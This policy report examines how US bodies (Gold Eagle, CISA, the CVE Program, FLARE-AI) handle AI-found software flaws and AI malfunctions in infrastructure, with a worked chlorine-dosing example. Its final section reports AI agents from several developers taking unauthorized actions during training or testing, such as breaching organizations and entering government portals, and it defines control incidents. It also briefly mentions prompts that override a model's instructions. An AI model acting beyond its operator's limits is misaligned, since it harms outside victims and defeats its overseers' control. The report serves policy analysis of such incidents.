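The last detailed public news of the AI-ISAC is from 3 February 2026, when Andersen spoke at an industry conference. He said agencies were still circulating a draft memo with a couple of options for setting it up, and that he knew of no timeline. There appears to have been no announcement since then that the center has opened, chosen a leader or started taking members. As of early December 2026, operators have no way to send it reports.

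By May, Andersen had become CISA's acting director, but the agency had weakened. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who said that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Two other sources said CISA had played a secondary role in the government's response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the government's later choices about who would run Gold Eagle.

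### The order behind Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The order doesn't mention the AI-ISAC.

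The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that teams don't get in each other's way, to find and confirm vulnerabilities itself, and to help decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse also coordinates the distribution of patches, the software updates that fix vulnerabilities. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already operating.

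Gold Eagle launched six weeks after the order, while the AI-ISAC had been a recommendation for more than six months when Andersen described the memo. The order set a deadline and named a person responsible for meeting it. The clearinghouse could also build on VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, whereas the AI-ISAC would need members, rules and a staff before it could start work.

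Executive Order 14409 also affects who can look for flaws first. The National Security Agency's director decides which AI models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the developers and the government can choose together. A utility or software maker among those partners could use the model to check its own software for flaws before criminals get a comparable tool. The order states that none of this creates a licensing requirement.

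The order provides no new money, and agencies must carry it out with whatever Congress has appropriated. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

### Who runs it

Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury Department and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations, how sensitive data would be protected, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs. CISA's involvement became clearer in August, when CISA and the Treasury launched the software that screens reports.

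The Treasury is an odd choice for a service that also covers hospitals and power grids. Its public statements suggest an early focus on financial institutions, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Large banks have many security engineers and already deal with the Treasury, so they may be good first partners. A rural water utility probably has no contact at the Treasury and will depend on CISA or its own ISAC to learn what Gold Eagle finds.

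The White House declined to name the companies taking part, Gold reported. They include developers of open-source AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. SC Media expected Anthropic to join because the company had promised to participate and to give officials early access to its threat intelligence reports. Such reports, which describe how people misuse a model, resemble what an AI-ISAC would circulate. For now, a developer can send them to the government without an AI-ISAC, but a utility has no assurance of seeing them.

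### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Suppose a security company has an AI model read the source code of a program that many water plants use to record sensor readings. The model reports that an unusually long sensor name would let a stranger run commands on a plant's computer. A person could have found the same flaw, but the model can check thousands of such programs in the time a person needs to check one or two.

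Ideally, teams coordinate before they start searching for flaws. Gold Eagle aims to spread researchers and their AI tools over as much software as possible, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If ten teams point similar models at the same popular web browser, they will mostly find the same flaws, and nobody will have checked the sensor program. Participation is voluntary, so Gold Eagle can suggest that a team search other software but can't require it.

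The security company then submits its finding for intake. The Record reported that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. A useful report would identify the program and version, point to the faulty code, and include a sensor name that triggers the problem.

The next step is validation, because AI models can describe flaws in convincing detail that don't exist. For example, another part of the program might already reject long names. An engineer, perhaps with an AI tool, would run the program on a test machine and try the long name. If nothing happens, the report can stop there, and the program's maintainers don't have to investigate it.

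The software also removes duplicates. Two other teams may have found the long-name problem and described it differently, one as a crash and the other as a way to take over the computer. If all the reports lead to the same few lines of code, the maintainers need only one case, which should keep the most serious description because a takeover is much more urgent than a crash.

A report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE and follows the usual disclosure process, according to CISA's August account in ExecutiveGov. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, published after the July launch, described the opposite order, in which anyone could report a flaw through VINCE, which would refer it to Gold Eagle. CISA's account is probably more reliable because it is later and CISA runs the disclosure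 program.

In practice, the difference between VINCE and Gold Eagle mainly affects where a report is first submitted. CISA advises people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A researcher who has found one flaw can report it directly to VINCE, while a team whose AI model has found several hundred can use Gold Eagle.

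The last steps are to set priorities and distribute patches. If attackers are already using the flaw in the sensor program, it should be fixed before a more severe flaw in a program that nobody connects to the internet. CISA's rules for federal agencies follow a similar logic and set deadlines as short as three days for high-risk flaws. Private operators don't have to meet those deadlines, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. A water plant that can't stop for a patch would gain more from instructions for blocking outside access to the sensor program until the next planned shutdown.

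At the July launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the vulnerabilities without leaks. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws in hospital and power company systems would be extremely valuable to an attacker. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf raised this risk in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. The information remains dangerous until operators install the patches.

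Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 Act. According to The Record, a senior White House official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the Act lapses.

### How many flaws?

The government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or turned into patches. The White House said only that intake had begun. The figure of 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month that appears in some coverage refers to Project Glasswing, a group of companies to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos. TechTarget cites it to show how fast AI can now find flaws.

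Even as an outside figure, it shows how much work validation could involve. At an hour per report, checking 10,000 reports would occupy more than sixty engineers for a month, not counting the time needed to write patches. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's staff losses include key experts in AI security, although Andersen insisted the agency was ready to play a leading role. AI tools could do much of the checking, but people would still have to decide how far to trust them.

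Specialists outside the government were cautious. In TechTarget, Fordham warned that a stream of raw automated alerts would wear out the staff who install patches. Joshua Copeland, a security director at the software company Crescendo, wanted minimum standards of evidence and a ranking that gives weight to flaws attackers already exploit. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. In August, Andersen himself told a security conference that organizations needed "ruthless prioritization".

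Gold Eagle is one of several such efforts. The Linux Foundation is using AI to secure open-source software, OpenAI has a program called Daybreak for checking and repairing flaws, and California announced its own AI cyber defense program in August. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts, including in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Software maintainers could therefore receive reports of the same flaw from several organizations, and Gold Eagle can remove only the duplicates that reach it.

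### Flaws that AI finds and failures of AI

Coverage of Gold Eagle uses phrases such as "AI vulnerability clearinghouse", which could lead an operator to think the flaws are in AI systems. The flaw in the sensor program is a *software flaw found by AI*, and the program itself contains no AI. Once an engineer has confirmed the flaw, it makes no difference whether a person or a model found it. The maintainers fix a few lines of code, and every plant can install the same patch.

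The dosing model that failed on wildfire ash may have no errors in its code, so an AI tool that read the code would find nothing wrong. Gold Eagle's steps are designed for software flaws that someone can confirm and patch, but the ash failure has no faulty line to confirm and no ordinary patch to distribute.

The two subjects overlap where an AI product has a conventional software flaw. MathGPT ran whatever program GPT-3 wrote, on a server that held a secret key. An AI tool that read the application's code could have found this flaw, and Gold Eagle could have handled it like any other. It is less clear how Gold Eagle would handle a prompt that causes a language model to ignore its instructions. The order covers "software vulnerabilities" without defining them, and such a prompt may work only on some attempts.

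Gold Eagle doesn't take reports of incidents either. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise companies to report an active incident through the existing channels.

### The White House task force

In October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", another body that will deal with infrastructure operators. It will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with those operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). As described, this role is close to the work CISA already does as national coordinator for critical infrastructure security.

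Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that CISA has had no visible part in the task force. CISA staff may still advise the group privately. Operators have spent years learning whom to call at CISA, and they recently lost their formal meetings with the government and have only partly regained them under ANCHOR-CI. A new group without CISA would have to rebuild those relationships or rely on existing ones.

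On 12 November, task force members discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI, an administration spokesperson told CNA. They also considered ways for operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, which is largely what the 2015 Act was meant to provide. The vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

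The standards for developers could be the most relevant agenda item for AI malfunctions, because a "safety incident" need not involve an attacker, while the other items concerned attacks and vulnerabilities. Much depends on the definition, and on whether it covers the small vendor that sells a dosing model as well as the companies that build the largest models. This account comes from the administration's own summary of a meeting, where members apparently only discussed options.

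For an operator deciding where to send a report at the beginning of December 2026, the choices look like this:

| What the operator has | JCDC | AI-ISAC as proposed | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of an attack on its AI | Accepts it, using the playbook's checklist | Would probably share it across sectors | Does not handle incidents |
| A flaw in an AI product | Accepts it, but sends new flaws to CISA's disclosure form | Might warn other users of the product | Handles conventional software flaws; unclear for malicious prompts |
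| A flaw that AI found in ordinary software | Mainly useful if attackers are exploiting it | Probably outside its main purpose | Confirms it, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE |
| An AI malfunction with no attacker | Outside the playbook on the narrow reading | Outside the proposal's wording | Does not handle it |

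## AI malfunctions and the limits of vulnerability sharing

On the most likely reading of their terms, JCDC, the proposed AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle all leave out AI malfunctions. The government could change that with a few sentences. But vulnerability sharing also relies on facts about software, several of which don't hold for a model that fails by itself.

### Why sharing works for software flaws

The Log4j flaw of December 2021 caused a difficult month for security staff, but it was well suited to information sharing. It was in specific lines of code in a named product, and every copy of the affected versions contained those lines, so a hospital could learn about its own risk from a test on another organization's server. Engineers could reproduce the flaw by sending the program a certain string of text, and the maintainers could fix it by releasing a new version. Anyone could look it up by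 its CVE identifier, and a utility could enter that identifier into a scanning tool to get a list of affected machines, even if nobody there understood the flaw.

Ordinary software doesn't always meet these conditions. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said inconsistent product names make it hard to link a flawed component to all the products that contain it. Other speakers wanted flaw reports to include a proof of concept, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch, because maintainers waste time on reports they can't reproduce.

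### Five kinds of malfunction

AI can malfunction for many reasons. The table compares five common ones with the conditions that the Log4j flaw met.

| Cause | In the product? | In every copy? | Reproducible elsewhere? | Fixable by the vendor? | Searchable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Partly; the model no longer matches its surroundings | Only where conditions have changed | With the site's recent data | Yes, often one site at a time | By version, with many false alarms |
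| Unfamiliar inputs | Yes, as a gap in training | Yes, but harmless where such inputs never occur | With the same inputs | Often, with new data or a limit on use | Only with a description of the inputs |
| Faulty sensor | No, unless the sensor itself has a design defect | Rarely | Yes, by entering the false reading | No; the operator repairs the sensor | Rarely |
| Bad update | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, by version |
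| Over-reliance by staff | No, though the display may encourage it | No | Hardly | Only partly, through design and training | No |

Drift is difficult to warn others about because two identical copies of a model can behave differently. Suppose two water plants run the same version of a dosing model, but new farms upstream have changed only the first plant's river. A warning to check for that version would alarm both plants, though the second has no problem. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at NIST's May workshop, Turri (2026) described the behavior of AI systems as tightly bound to their context of use, their data and the model's components.

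Malfunctions caused by unfamiliar inputs are more like ordinary vulnerabilities. Every copy of the model has the same gap in its training, and a particular input triggers the malfunction, much as a particular string triggered the Log4j flaw. But an attacker can send a string anywhere in the world, whereas conditions such as a river full of wildfire ash occur only in some places.

When a sensor is faulty, the model may still work as its developers intended. If a dirty probe shows twice the actual chlorine level, a model that lowers the dose is responding correctly to a false reading. The vendor could quickly reproduce the bad dose and find nothing in the model to repair.

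Over-reliance on AI is a staff habit that no vendor can patch. Operators who have watched a model get the chemical dose right for two years may stop testing samples by hand, so a small error lasts much longer than it would have before. Other plants would probably learn more from an honest account of such a case than from most software advisories.

It can also take a long time to identify the cause. Turri notes that engineers often struggle to work out underlying causes from what they can observe, and that problems can arise during data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident. If a vendor retrains a dosing model on storm data to fix one failure, the new version may do worse in a drought.

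### A worked example: chlorine after a storm

A hypothetical plant treats 10 million gallons of river water a day, and a model sets the chlorine dose. Some of the chlorine is used up reacting with organic matter and other substances in the water. Engineers call this amount the *demand* and the amount left over the *residual*. The residual keeps killing microbes as the water travels through the pipes. The plant's target residual is 1.0 milligram per liter (mg/L).

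The right dose is the demand plus the residual. In dry weather the demand is 1.5 mg/L, so the model correctly sets a dose of 2.5 mg/L. Then a storm washes soil and leaves into the river, and the demand rises to 2.6 mg/L, so the dose should be 3.6 mg/L. But the model keeps the dose at 2.5 mg/L because the vendor trained it on three dry years in which demand never exceeded 1.8 mg/L.

Operators convert a dose into pounds of chlorine with a standard formula:

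pounds per day = million gallons a day × mg/L × 8.34

The 8.34 is the weight in pounds of a gallon of water. One mg/L in water is about one part per million by weight, so each mg/L takes 8.34 pounds of chlorine for every million gallons.

- Chlorine fed: 10 × 2.5 × 8.34 = 208.5 pounds a day
- Chlorine needed: 10 × 3.6 × 8.34 = 300.2 pounds a day

The plant is about 92 pounds, or 31 percent, short. No residual remains because the water can use up 2.6 mg/L and the pumps supply only 2.5 mg/L.

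Federal rules do not allow plants that treat surface water to let the residual in water entering the distribution system stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. This plant is below that minimum. To meet it, the plant would have needed a dose of 2.8 mg/L, or 233.5 pounds a day, only 25 pounds more than it fed.

Suppose the chlorine residual drops below 0.2 mg/L at 1:00 a.m. and an alarm sounds ten minutes later. The analyzer has given two false alarms this month, and the model's screen displays a normal dose, so the operator assumes the probe is dirty. At 3:30 she tests a sample by hand and finds no chlorine. She turns the model off and sets the dose to 3.6 mg/L herself. By 4:15 the residual is back above the minimum.

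The low residual lasted three and a quarter hours, so the plant stayed within the four-hour limit, but it still has to notify the state by the end of the next business day. The state will learn how low the residual fell and for how long, but the federal rule doesn't require the plant to say which software set the dose.

Many real plants would have caught this sooner. A simple controller can raise the dose whenever the measured residual falls, and engineers can program the pump to ignore model outputs outside safe limits. The plant in the example had only an alarm and a person who had learned to distrust it. Its failure therefore involved unfamiliar inputs, an unreliable sensor and over-reliance, and engineers could disagree about which was the main cause.

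### The storm on CISA's checklist

The plant's manager decides to tell CISA anyway and opens the playbook's second checklist.

| Row | What the plant could enter | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A first-hand account, with high confidence; "incident" and "vulnerability" are both debatable labels | Partly |
| First detection | The time of the alarm; no entry point, address or file hash | Partly |
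| System and network vulnerabilities | No known flaw that anyone could attack | No |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | The model's name, version, task and vendor | Yes |
| Affected users or victims | Water sector, region, number of customers, hours of low residual | Yes |
| Broader impacts | Extra testing, the notice to the state, other plants that may run the model | Yes |
| Mitigations | Manual dosing and, later, fixed limits on the pump | Yes |
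| Attribution and malicious actor | Nothing | No |
| Technical data and analysis | No attack technique, malicious prompt or malware | No |

The manager can fill in four rows completely and two partly. Under a generous reading, the manager might fill in more by treating the gap in training as a vulnerability, which the playbook's wider definition arguably allows, and sensor readings as technical data.

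The larger problem is that the manager could fill in every applicable line of the checklist and still leave out most of what another plant needs. The checklist has no line for input conditions, such as the water's cloudiness, temperature, organic content and chlorine demand that night. Another operator would want these to compare with the worst days on its own river.

It doesn't include the training range either. In this case, demand in the training data never exceeded 1.8 mg/L. Plant operators who knew this could write a rule the same day to switch to manual dosing whenever demand exceeds that level. The vendor probably knows the figure, but the operators may never have seen it.

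Information about the alarms and the human response is also missing. It would help other plants to know that the alarm worked, and that two earlier false alarms had made it less useful. The operator, for understandable reasons, took two hours and twenty minutes to test the water after the alarm, and a plant with the same analyzer and display might expect a similar delay.

CISA's processing could then remove more information from the report. Staff remove harmless indicators before passing a report on, and every indicator in the storm report is harmless. The report might list the dosing server, the pump's controller and the vendor's update site. An analyst who followed the procedure strictly would delete all three, leaving no indicators to send.

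Sensor readings aren't indicators in the usual sense, so a sensible analyst would keep them. But CISA also removes anything that identifies the victim, and the river, the date of the storm and the plant's output could together point to one city. The warning might then read "A dosing model at a US water plant set too little chlorine after heavy rain," which would give an operator little to act on.

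A better warning would be "Version 4.2 may underdose when chlorine demand exceeds 1.8 mg/L," which identifies no plant and gives every customer of the vendor something to check. Whoever prepares the warning has to know to keep that sentence, and a water engineer at the sector's ISAC seems more likely to know this than a malware analyst at CISA.

### Malfunctions that fit the usual channels

Suppose sixty water plants license the same dosing model, and the vendor sends them an update that mistakenly reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. The model would then calculate doses for water far hotter than any river.

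This malfunction meets every condition that the Log4j flaw met. It is in the product and in every copy of the new version. Anyone can reproduce it by entering a temperature, the vendor can withdraw the update, and operators can search for the version number. Within the hour, CISA or the water sector's ISAC could warn operators to go back to the previous version. They would need the same contact lists and on-call staff as for an attack, even though no attacker was involved.

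A flaw in one model can spread to dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A bad update to that model could therefore make all of them malfunction at once, including products whose users don't know which model they use.

It is also practical to accept reports before anyone knows the cause, because the cause can stay uncertain for years. In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed that the setting for lye had jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and he quickly changed it back. The sheriff announced that a hacker had changed the setting through the plant's remote-access software. Within a week, CISA and other agencies published a national advisory on the case. Two years later, the city's former manager said an employee had probably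 made a mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

No AI was involved at Oldsmar, but the first hours of an incident involving an AI model that controls chemical dosing would look much the same. CISA's advisory was useful even if there was no attack, because plants with old software and shared remote-access passwords needed to fix those weaknesses anyway. If the plant had waited until it could prove an attack, it might never have reported anything.

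### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known precedent for handling a malfunction through cybersecurity channels is the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a defective update to the Windows version of its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first input value when it had received only twenty. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows itself.

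Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. They included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that crashed whenever they started couldn't easily download a repair. Staff often had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete a file.

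CISA published an alert the same day. It worked with CrowdStrike, other governments and infrastructure operators to assess the effects and help with recovery, and it directed people to CrowdStrike's repair instructions. It also warned that criminals were using the confusion to send phishing emails. CrowdStrike had been among the first companies to join JCDC, so it already had a working relationship with CISA.

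On the narrow reading of "without lawful authority", the CrowdStrike outage wasn't an incident, because customers had authorized the company to update their machines. CISA helped anyway, which is good evidence that the agency can act on a malfunction when enough people need it to, even if it doesn't meet the definition.

The CrowdStrike outage is weaker evidence about AI. The fault was in conventional code, and it was obvious because millions of screens turned blue on the same morning. A dosing model that feeds 31 percent too little chlorine produces no error message. CrowdStrike also found the cause itself, and CISA mostly spread reliable information. CISA could do the same for a vendor that had discovered its own bad update, but it could do much less for a plant that had noticed odd doses and didn't yet know why.

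### When does an AI flaw get a CVE identifier?

CISA is one of many organizations that decide whether a problem counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program authorizes several hundred organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. Many are software companies that do this for flaws in their own products. If the dosing model's vendor were one of them, it would usually be the first to decide whether a problem in its model counted as a vulnerability.

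The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation assigns identifiers for software related to the Erlang programming language. It follows the CVE glossary in defining a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability "when exploited". The foundation also requires that the problem exist in a released product. It notes that the CVE Program deliberately leaves many borderline cases to each authority's judgment instead of setting strict rules. The program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, still have a section on judgment alongside the one on deciding what is a vulnerability.

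The chlorine failure doesn't meet this definition, because "exploited" implies a person acting with a purpose and the failure was caused by a storm. Integrity is also a problem, as it is in the playbook, because nobody altered the model.

AI has been difficult for the program even where attackers are involved. In January 2025, its AI working group was still trying to clarify terms and set limits on when to assign identifiers, according to the CVE Program (2025). By October, the group had a draft playbook for companies that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and *deserialization* bugs, in which a program that loads a model file can run an attacker's code. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

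MathGPT fits that view well, since the flaw was in the application and not in GPT-3. With an identifier for the application, people would have known what to fix. NVIDIA likewise argues that identifiers usually should not be attached to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. NVIDIA publishes both models and frameworks, so it has an interest in which of them receive identifiers, but its argument is sound for most attacks.

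CVE identifiers work less well when products share a faulty model. If fifty products use a model that fails on the same input, giving each product its own identifier would hide the common cause. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that poisoning and similar attacks also fall outside the CVE Program's categories, because sharing systems assume flaws that a patch or a change of settings can fix. Malfunctions are even further from the program's purpose than these attacks. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts identifiers from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, with no separate category for malfunctions.

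The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the VINCE platform, defines a vulnerability somewhat more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone or something violate a security policy, including an unwritten one. This definition doesn't depend on whether a model contains faulty code. If a utility's assistant should never reveal customers' addresses and a certain prompt makes it do so, that is a violation, even if engineers can't identify the part of the model responsible.

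CERT/CC staff and Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report of an AI flaw that reaches VINCE from a new reporting system called FLARE-AI. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the developers and other companies whose products may share the flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, told the university that they can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a note about the vulnerability. This could solve the problem of fifty products sharing one flaw. But the test still concerns security policy, and a rule that drinking water must contain enough chlorine is a safety policy.

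The CVE Program would probably be right to refuse the chlorine case. The program issued 48,171 identifiers in 2025, and one analyst expected about 70,000 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Participants in the program's July forum already complained of duplicates, false positives and flaws that AI tools had invented. A water utility that scans its network for CVE identifiers expects to find things an attacker could use, and thousands of entries about poor forecasts would make the list less useful for that. A separate list could still give each AI failure a name that all organizations use, as CVE does for vulnerabilities.

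### Proposals for wider flaw reports

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) was an early proposal for a process modeled on coordinated disclosure but open to flaws that aren't security problems. The published version, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, added an independent panel to settle disputes and longer *model cards*, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs. A card for the dosing model could have stated the range of chlorine demand in its training data, and the operator would then have known before the storm that 2.6 mg/L was outside that range.

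Cattell and colleagues also hold that a report about machine learning must be statistically valid. A single crash proves that ordinary software has a bug, but a model is expected to be wrong sometimes, so a single wrong answer proves very little. If the vendor promises that the dose will be close enough on 95 percent of days, one bad night is consistent with that promise, which allows for a miss one day in twenty.

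Suppose that three plants in different states each report a bad dose the first time chlorine demand passes 1.8 mg/L. If the model's errors were random, the probability of all three would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. The errors are evidently not random, and the vendor's 95 percent is an average that hides a predictable failure. A single plant may see one such storm a year, so it would need years to establish this. Three plants could establish it in a season by sharing reports, but only if the reports included the chlorine demand.

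A broader effort began at a 2024 workshop on how outsiders test AI systems. Participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programs at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Shayne Longpre and others developed the proposal in a 2025 paper. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version that many of the same people then built.

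They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The main difference from CERT/CC's test is that this definition covers safety as well as security. The chlorine failure easily meets it, without any need to argue about lawful authority or exploitation.

To design the system, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Three let people report anonymously, and eight involved some coordination with other organizations. Five accepted reports of hazards, which are conditions that may lead to an incident. CISA's form was for security incidents and CERT/CC's was for vulnerabilities, so neither was among the five.

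FLARE-AI has up to thirty fields, six of them required, and opens with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, including harm to infrastructure, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If the answer to the second is no, the form skips its questions about attackers, so the water plant's manager would not have to leave rows blank as on CISA's checklist. The third question concerns child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to attach to a report.

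The second question is hard to answer because a person who knew about the gap in the dosing model could wait for a storm and then disable the alarm. The manager might answer yes, and the form would then classify the failure as a security concern. That could help, since more of the recipients deal with security, but it would also draw attention away from the description of the storm and toward questions about an attacker who doesn't exist.

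The completed form produces a machine-readable file, and the sender chooses who receives it. The system can send one report to AI developers, incident databases, CERT/CC and others. It doesn't keep a central copy by default, which lowers the risk of someone stealing a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

For infrastructure operators, the main weakness lies with the organizations that receive the reports. A form that covers more kinds of problems doesn't oblige CISA or CERT/CC to accept them. If the plant sends them the chlorine report, their staff could reasonably decide that it isn't a vulnerability and close it. The incident databases would accept it, but they mostly publish accounts for researchers and can't alert another water plant's control room that night.

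FLARE-AI's designers also had other users in mind. They focused on general-purpose AI, such as large language models, and consulted organizations including AI developers, universities and security groups, as well as one person from CISA, but no water or power utility. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

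### A thin public record

All of this is difficult to test against real malfunctions because very little public information exists about those in US infrastructure. There appears to be no detailed public account of a machine-learning model causing harm at a US water utility. The clearest cases come from healthcare, where hospitals employ researchers who publish.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had made it raise too many false alarms. The model was developed by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university later examined 24 hospitals that used it and found that daily alerts had risen by 43 percent at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. One vendor's model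 had malfunctioned at many hospitals at about the same time and for the same reason, so a warning from the first hospital could have helped the rest.

The electricity sector has a more ambiguous case. On 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, the grid operator PJM underestimated peak demand by several thousand megawatts. PJM's forecasting tools include neural networks, a type of machine-learning model, and PJM linked the error to a sudden deep freeze on a holiday weekend, which had few parallels in past data. This closely resembles a model failing on unfamiliar inputs, but human forecasters can also misjudge such a day. Breakdowns at power plants, especially gas-fired ones, were a bigger problem, and PJM got through the storm without cutting customers off. Federal regulators studied the event as a cold-weather reliability problem, so a search for AI failures would probably miss it.

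The record could be thin because these failures are rare. Many utilities still use AI only to advise staff, and fixed limits on pumps and breakers stop some errors before they do harm. The record could also be thin because nobody records these failures as AI failures. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them. The chlorine plant's failure would appear in the state's files as three and a quarter hours of low residual after a storm, with no mention of a model.

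## AI agents that intrude without a human attacker

More is publicly known about agent intrusions than about malfunctions, because intrusions affect people outside the company that runs the AI. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half reached an outside party. The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the real number of cases above 80, though Mitiga stands to gain from a higher figure.

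An intrusion by an AI agent acting without a human attacker looks like a cyberattack to the victim and an AI malfunction to the developer. The victim finds unauthorized access to its system and naturally assumes that a person was behind it. The developer finds that its model went beyond its instructions. Researchers call this *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended.

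For the AI's developer, this kind of intrusion is an "SI control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined the term in October as an incident in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. The term covers more than intrusions. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized control of physical equipment, so it would also apply if a utility's own agent opened the wrong valve.

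### Who knew what, and when

In the table, "unclear" marks a date that public accounts don't seem to settle.

| Event | Detection | Victim told | Authorities told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Some OpenAI staff knew for weeks | Unclear | Unclear | Early September, after Reuters reported it |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
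| Google's Gemini commits a breach, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Possibly August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is a government) | By 24 September, by Australia |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; unclear for OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
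| OpenAI agents probe US government sites, summer | Unclear | In the weeks before 25 September | Same (the victims are agencies) | 25 September |
| Anthropic model files visa forms, May and August | Unclear | Unclear, but by Anthropic itself | Same (the victim is an agency) | October, by Anthropic |

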